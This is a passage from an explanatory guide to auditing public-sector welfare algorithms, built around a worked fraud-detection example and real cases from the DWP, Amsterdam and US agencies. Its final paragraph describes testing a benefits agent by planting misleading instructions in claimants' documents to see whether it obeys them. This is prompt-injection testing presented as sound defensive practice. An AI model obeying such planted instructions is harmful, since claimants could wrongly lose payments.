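| 11. Publication | Govern and Manage, without a duty to publish | None |

An organisation can turn any of these steps into a formality, so a reviewer needs to know what a faked step looks like.

### Trigger and scope

A written rule should determine which systems need a full assessment, so that the decision isn't left to the team that wants to launch the software. The city's rule might cover any software that affects a person's income, however much or little staff rely on its output. The assessment should cover everything between a claim and its consequences: the model, the caseworkers, the letters they send and the power to suspend payments. The evidence for these decisions is an inventory entry that gives the system's category, the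 reasons for it, anything the assessors left out, and the name of the official who approved the omission.

The easiest way to fake this step is to put the system in a lower category. US federal agencies have to answer questions about impacts, monitoring and appeals only for AI that they class as high-impact. *Palimpsestic Accountability in the US Federal AI Inventories* (Das, Vashistha and colleagues, 2026) traced 272 uses that agencies had classed as affecting rights or safety in 2024. A year later, 44 of them were outside the high-impact category. Of these, 28 had moved straight to the ordinary category, which required no explanation, and agencies gave none for 18. Agencies had to formally explain entries in an intermediate category, but the Justice Department used the same sentence for all 32 of its entries. Some of the changes may have been correct, since the government had revised its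 definitions, but a reader can't tell which.

A narrow definition can have the same effect. In October 2026 an MP asked Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) how many claims AI had referred for investigation, and how the results differed between groups. The minister replied that the department does not use AI to "refer claims directly for fraud investigation", and she gave no figures by group (UK Parliament, *Social Security Benefits*, 2026). But the DWP has a model that refers risky requests for advance payments to staff, who check them for fraud. The answer may be accurate if a request for an advance is not a claim and a check is not an investigation. A scope based on what happens to people would include the model either way.

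### Purpose, and doing without the software

The organisation next writes down the problem it wants to solve and compares the software with other solutions, including not using it. It gives figures for each option as evidence. Suppose the vendor expects the software to catch 80 percent of fraud and wrongly flag 5 percent of honest claimants. The software would flag 160 of the 200 people committing fraud and 490 of the 9,800 honest claimants, or 650 people in all. If caseworkers investigated 650 claimants at random, they would find about 13 cases of fraud, so the software looks much better than random checks.

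But the city's caseworkers don't choose at random. If one in five of the cases they pick involves fraud, they already find 130 fraud cases with the same effort, and the software adds 30. An assessor can easily fake this step by comparing a system with the worst available alternative.

DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025) is an unusually full assessment of a real tool of this kind, software that scores requests for advances on Universal Credit, a benefit for people with low incomes. The department considered two alternatives, doing nothing and demanding evidence from every applicant, and rejected both. The assessment does not compare options between these extremes, such as checking one simple fact for everyone. It reports that the model is about three times as effective at finding fraud as a control sample, but gives no figure for the money saved. The head of the department later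 told MPs that the model had directly saved less than £5 million in three years, as Trendall (2026) reported in *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?* The DWP did not say whether this exceeded the cost of the model. Without figures for both savings and cost, nobody can judge whether the model's benefit justifies the checks on honest applicants.

### The people affected and the harms

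An assessment should list the people a system affects, including those who never deal with it, such as a claimant's children. Consultation has to happen early enough to change the design, so the assessment should record people's requests and the organisation's answers, with dates.

Amsterdam consulted its Participation Council, a group of 15 benefit recipients, advocates and others, while it was building Smart Check. According to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), their comments led the city to use fewer variables and to exclude age. In March 2022 the council asked the city to drop the project, arguing that the algorithm was "disproportionate" when only about 3 percent of applications were fraudulent. The city, which had approval from its data protection officer and the consultancy Deloitte, continued with the project. Readers of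 a form that recorded only whether affected groups were consulted would not have learned that the council opposed it.

O'Neil's method turns such objections into a list. Each entry gives a group, a result that would be worse for that group, and the measurement that would reveal the problem.

| Who | Harm | Measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Honest claimants | A needless investigation | Share of honest claimants whom the software flags |
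| Honest claimants from a minority | Needless investigations more often than others | The same share for each group |
| Families under investigation | Weeks without money | How many lose payments, and for how long |
| People who read the language poorly | Losing a benefit because they misunderstood a letter | Missed deadlines, by first language |
| People in need | Not applying, for fear of an investigation | Applications before and after launch |

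The internal audit's failure analysis adds an account of how each harm could happen and how severe it would be. If investigators take six weeks per case and the city stops payments meanwhile, 490 wrong flags would leave honest families without money for a total of 2,940 weeks. One of the hypothetical cases Raji and colleagues use is a tool that screens reports of child abuse, where a false alarm may separate a family and a missed case may leave a child dead, a difference that an average error rate would hide.

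In practice, answers are often much less detailed. Das and colleagues found that agencies had left the question on potential impacts blank for 44.9 percent of the high-impact systems they were using, mostly at the Department of Veterans Affairs. For a résumé-screening tool already in use, one agency wrote that the impacts "will be identified during AI Impact Assessment". Other entries named a governance process instead of a harm. A useful entry identifies who could be harmed, which error would cause the harm and who would notice.

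### Pass marks before tests

Before anyone sees a result, the city writes down which results would lead it to proceed, change the software or stop. Suppose it keeps its earlier limit, under which honest claimants from a minority may be at most 1.25 times as likely to be flagged as other honest claimants, and now requires this to hold even after allowing for chance. It also requires that at least one in three of the people flagged be committing fraud. Officials sign and date the limits and give the regulator a copy, which makes the limits hard to change later.

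Raji and colleagues acknowledge that engineers will want to know how close to equal a system's results must be, but they leave the question open, and statistics can't answer it. The one-in-three limit means the city accepts two needless investigations for each case of fraud it finds, and claimants should have a say in whether that is tolerable.

An assessment can set a pass mark that is too weak to fail anything. The DWP treats it as a good sign if a group that the model refers less often also has referrals that are correct less often. The model referred couples at 0.83 times the rate for single claimants, and their referrals were correct 0.24 times as often. Both figures are below 1, so couples met the test and the department called the results consistent. But if referrals of couples are correct only about a quarter as often, the model is probably still referring too many of them. The DWP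 also labels any ratio outside 0.80 to 1.25 "notable", but attaches no fixed consequence to the label.

### Testing the software

The city tests the software on claimants whose true circumstances it knows, and the vendor's forecast turns out to be right.

| | Committing fraud | Honest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 160 | 490 | 650 |
| Not flagged | 40 | 9,310 | 9,350 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

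Only 160 of the 650 flags are right, about one in four, so the software falls short of the minimum of one in three. A vendor could hide this by reporting that the software classifies 94.7 percent of claimants correctly. That is true, but software that never flagged anyone would classify 98 percent of them correctly.

The comparison between groups is harder. Suppose the test data include 400 honest claimants from a minority and the software flags 20 of them, or 5 percent, the same as for everyone else. The result looks perfectly equal, but with so few people it is imprecise:

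5% ± 1.96 × √(0.05 × 0.95 / 400) = 5% ± 2.1 percentage points

The 95 percent interval therefore runs from roughly 3 to 7 percent. The city's limit for this group is 1.25 times 5 percent, or 6.25 percent. That lies inside the interval, so the test can't show whether the software meets the limit. If the measured rate stayed at 5 percent, the city would need about 1,170 honest claimants from the minority to bring the top of the interval down to 6.25 percent. A small sample can still expose a large gap. If the software had flagged 15 percent of the 400, the interval would have been about 11.5 to 18.5 percent, and the city could have rejected the software at once.

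These calculations require the city to know which claimants are honest, and past investigations are a poor guide because caseworkers chose whom to investigate. Amsterdam trained its model on 3,400 earlier investigations, and Sennay Ghebreab of the University of Amsterdam warned that such data carry past biases into the model. Investigating a random sample of claimants, whatever their score, solves this problem. The DWP similarly mixes control cases with the risky ones it sends to staff.

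The department had less success with data on groups, because too few of the applicants whom the model flagged had answered its optional equality questions. It could test for differences by age, but not by race, sex or any other legally protected characteristic. Applicants aged 55 to 65 were 2.8 times as likely to be referred as those aged 35 to 44, but their referrals were correct only 0.58 times as often. The department published these results and cautioned that an even larger figure for people over 65 came from a tiny group. Amnesty International told MPs that the department may have built systems that are "untestable for discrimination". The city could avoid this lack of data by paying for a voluntary, confidential survey of its random sample.

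### Testing the people who use it

Assessments often rely on the assurance that a person makes the final decision. The DWP gave this assurance again in November 2026 about a new model that selects Universal Credit claims for review, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026). How much human review protects claimants depends on how often the reviewer corrects the software. If the city's caseworkers clear 90 percent of the 490 honest people the software flags, 49 will lose money they are owed. If the caseworkers trust the software too much and clear only 70 percent, 147 people will lose that money.

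The city can measure this by giving caseworkers old files with known answers and showing only half of the caseworkers the software's flag. If those who see the flag wrongly accuse more people than those who don't, the city needs to retrain them or hide the flag. The DWP already hides its model's risk rating from staff and doesn't tell them that the model chose the case. This is a good safeguard, but the department counts a referral as correct whenever staff refuse the payment, even if the refusal was a mistake.

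US agencies have done little to show that staff are ready. Das and colleagues found that only 18.1 percent of the high-impact systems in use had established training for their operators, and the entries for those systems did not describe what operators learned about overriding the output.

Testing the human decision-makers also provides the baseline for judging the software. Amsterdam found that its first model wrongly flagged men and people without Dutch nationality more often, whereas its caseworkers wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often. Replacing the caseworkers with that model would have shifted the wrongful flags from some groups to others.

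Some failures appear only when an auditor follows people through the whole process. Galdón-Clavell (2026), in *Applied and Filtered*, examined about 497,000 records from a public employment service in Barcelona, where staff search a commercial platform and draw up shortlists for employers. Overall results for men and women were statistically indistinguishable. But for jobs with mid-range salaries, women reached the shortlist at 0.79 times men's rate, and nobody aged 55 or over appeared in the process, although that age group made up 15.6 percent of the city's workforce. An audit that compared only the candidates in the system would have missed their absence. Staff also did not record their search keywords, so the audit could not determine how much their choices contributed to these disparities.

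### The decision to proceed, change or stop

The software has failed the one-in-three limit, so the city can't launch it as is. The city asks the vendor to make the software flag only stronger cases. On data the vendor has not seen, the new version catches 60 percent of fraud and wrongly flags 2 percent of honest claimants.

| | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud caught | 160 | 120 |
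| Fraud missed | 40 | 80 |
| Honest people flagged | 490 | 196 |
| Share of flags that are right | 25% | 38% |

The second version passes, at the price of 40 more missed cases. It spares 294 honest people.

The minority's error rate is still uncertain, and the improvement makes it harder to check against the limit. At an error rate of 2 percent, the limit for the minority is 2.5 percent, and the city would need about 3,000 honest claimants from the group to confirm that the software meets it, which it may not have. Officials would launch the software permanently if they saw only the equal percentages. If they also saw the interval, they should instead approve a pilot of, say, six months, keep paying everyone under investigation, and continue the random checks. If the data are still inconclusive after the pilot, the city has to decide openly whether to accept the uncertainty or stop using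 the software.

The evidence for this step is a signed record of who decided, on which results, and what would have changed their decision. A sham assessment recommends proceeding, with monitoring, whatever the tests show. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* presents invented cases in which the company improves a smile detector for photo booths and then approves it, but may cancel the child abuse tool. Amsterdam's team knew that the city would end the project if they couldn't correct the bias. They corrected it in the laboratory by giving some past cases more weight, but the city stopped the project because the live pilot was biased against women, as Rainforest Journalism Fund describes. The DWP found that its model was "not working as effectively as we would expect" for some age groups, and decided to keep using it while retraining it. That may have been reasonable, but the department named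 no result that would have made it switch the model off.

### Appeals and monitoring

A claimant under investigation needs to know what the city suspects and how to reply. Someone other than the original caseworker should hear her appeal and have the authority to restore her money. If the city finds a fault in the software, it should reopen past cases itself, because many affected people won't know they have grounds to complain. The evidence is a log of appeals that records how long each took and how it ended.

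If nobody manages to use an appeal process, an organisation can present the low number of appeals as a sign of satisfaction. Test appeals would expose this, as test calls did in New York. The log also leaves out honest people whom investigators clear, who have nothing to appeal even if they waited weeks for money. The city has to count those delays separately. The DWP reports a median delay of one day for applicants whom the model flagged and staff approved, but some could have waited much longer. A right of appeal also doesn't make up for ignoring people earlier. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* describes research in which the prospect of an appeal raised benefit recipients' trust in AI only slightly.

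Monitoring means repeating the tests after launch and specifying in advance what will trigger a new assessment. Changes to the model, the data, the law or the staff's instructions are obvious triggers. Conditions outside the system can also change while the software stays the same. If fraud fell from 2 percent of claimants to 1 percent, the second version would flag 60 guilty and 198 honest people. Only 23 percent of its flags would be right, which is below the city's limit. In Barcelona, the gap between men's and women's chances of reaching a shortlist shrank from 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to 1.3 in 2022, so a single assessment would have misled readers a few years later.

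A trigger works best as a number. According to DWP's transparency record *Universal Credit Advances Model*, the department retrains the model after a "significant reduction in performance" or if an assessment finds disparities. Without a number, people can argue at length about whether a reduction is significant. An annual review date is also a weak trigger, because an organisation that only wants to appear watchful can meet it by copying last year's answers.

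### Independent review and publication

Raji and colleagues acknowledge that internal auditors share an interest with the company they examine, and they want internal audits to leave documents that outsiders can use. An independent reviewer would check when the pass marks were set, repeat the calculations, draw her own sample of files and talk to caseworkers. Her report should list what she asked to see and did not get. A review based only on a summary provides little independent verification.

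The city must secure this access before it buys the software. In Barcelona, the company behind the recruitment platform did not tell either the employment service or the auditor how it matched and ranked candidates. Galdón-Clavell, who works for the audit company Eticas, reported the missing information as a finding. The audit also stated that its funding restricted it to bias and fairness, so readers know it did not test privacy.

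Reviewers can also find that no action is necessary. The IMA, which protects the rights of EU citizens in Britain, looked into concerns that the DWP's processing of advances discriminated against some nationalities. Its paper *DWP's fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026) records that it took no further action.

The published version should contain the purpose, the alternatives, the limits, the results for each group with their margins of error, the decision and the reviewer's opinion. The DWP's record shows that publication can depend on outside pressure. Computer Weekly's *DWP 'fairness analysis' reveals bias in AI fraud detection system* explains that the department's February 2024 analysis found disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality, but became public only after a freedom of information request. Big Brother Watch's *Secretive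 DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions' Rights at Risk* adds that the department went to court to keep details of the model's data risks secret. The DWP published its next analysis itself in July 2025.

The department still withholds 17 fields of the model's transparency record because it says they could help fraudsters. That is a good reason to hide which details of a claim raise its score, but not to hide error rates, since knowing how many honest people the software flags doesn't make cheating easier.

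Published disclosures can also lose information over time. In 2024 the Department of Veterans Affairs disclosed that a tool that scores patients' care needs used race or ethnicity, sex and age. Das and colleagues found that the 2025 entry left those fields blank without explanation. The city should keep every version of its assessment online and mark what changed.

### Where the rival views still disagree

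Supporters of the NIST framework, testable criteria, outside scrutiny and self-assessment all want an organisation to know what its system is for, look for harms, test the system and keep records, so they can accept most of the early steps. They disagree most about public pass marks, outside access and the power to stop a system.

Lam and colleagues want public pass criteria that an auditor can verify, while NIST leaves limits to the organisation. Critics of a fixed threshold doubt that one number can suit many uses. O'Neil has argued for both precision and flexibility. The headline of an AlgorithmWatch interview, *Lawmakers should provide rule-based descriptions*, quotes her as wanting such descriptions of what it means not to be racist, but her memo rejects a detailed rule for all algorithms. The two positions are compatible if the law sets numbers for particular uses. Her memo gives the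 example of Meta's settlement with the US Justice Department over housing advertisements. The settlement specified the harm, how to measure it and the thresholds to meet. Where no law sets a number, publishing the organisation's own limit before launch would at least let people object to it.

Companies resist outside access to protect their secrets. *Outsider Oversight* would give accredited outsiders a legal right to such access. Amsterdam showed that deep access is practical for a public body. After a public records request, the city gave journalists several versions of Smart Check and data on real applicants, and they independently confirmed the bias in the first model. But the city had already abandoned the system. A company still selling its product has more to lose, which favours confidential access for accredited reviewers over full disclosure.

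The power to stop a system is the hardest of the three to agree on, because it takes the final decision away from the organisation. If Amsterdam's Participation Council had held that power in March 2022, the applicants in the pilot would not have faced a biased system, but the city would not have learned whether its corrections worked in practice. A more modest rule would hold an organisation to limits it set itself. If the benefits software crossed one, the city would have to switch it off until an independent reviewer agreed that the city had fixed the problem. Businesses might accept this more readily than a veto by outsiders, but it protects people only if the limits are strict enough.

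### Low-risk systems

Raji and colleagues say an organisation can apply their method in full or in a lighter form. The best way to lighten it is to answer the same questions more briefly. Suppose a city buys software that sorts incoming email by department. A one-page assessment could state the software's purpose, its worst likely error, the result of a test on a few hundred messages, the person responsible and the date of the next check. The city could skip the outside reviewer and consult only the staff who read the email.

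The shortest assessment should still ask what harm a system could do. Even a photo booth with a smile detector may never photograph people who smile differently, such as some autistic people. Software that sorts a city's messages could leave one about an eviction in the wrong inbox for a week, so the city might require it to send anything that mentions eviction to a person. The short assessment should also specify what would call for a full one, such as using the software to decide whose message gets an answer first.

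### General-purpose models and agents

A general-purpose model has too many uses for one assessment to cover. O'Neil says that nobody can audit ChatGPT or Facebook's news feed comprehensively, and recommends examining the most serious combinations of people and harms one at a time, such as teenagers and eating disorders. She illustrates why context matters with a diabetes risk score, which a doctor could use to keep a patient well and an employer could use as a pretext not to hire that patient. The developer can test the model's general abilities and dangers, but each organisation that uses it has to assess its own use.

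Suppose the city wants a language model to summarise claimants' files. The main harm might be a summary that omits evidence in the claimant's favour. If the city checks 300 summaries and finds no serious omissions, the true rate could still be as high as about 1 percent, because the upper limit of the 95 percent confidence interval for a test with no failures is roughly three divided by the number of cases. Among 10,000 claimants, up to about 100 could have a summary with a serious omission. The city could respond by making caseworkers read the original file before they refuse a claim. Its contract should also require the developer to announce new versions of the model, since each could make the test out of date.

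For agents, which carry out a series of actions on their own, the scope should include a list of what the agent can access and do, like the one the OCC suggests to banks. An agent for the benefits office might collect bank records, write to claimants and suspend payments. Small error rates add up over a long task. If each of 20 steps succeeds 99 percent of the time, and errors are independent, the whole task succeeds only 82 percent of the time. The city should therefore set pass marks for complete tasks, with a separate, stricter one for suspending payments.

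A benefits agency can test an AI agent in a copy of its computer systems with invented claimants. Some of the claimants' documents should contain misleading instructions, to check whether the agent obeys them. Staff should practise stopping the agent halfway through a task and undoing its actions. If they can't reliably reverse a suspension of benefits before the claimant's rent is due, the agent should only draft suspensions and leave a caseworker to issue them. Any new permission should trigger a reassessment, even if the model behind the agent has not changed.
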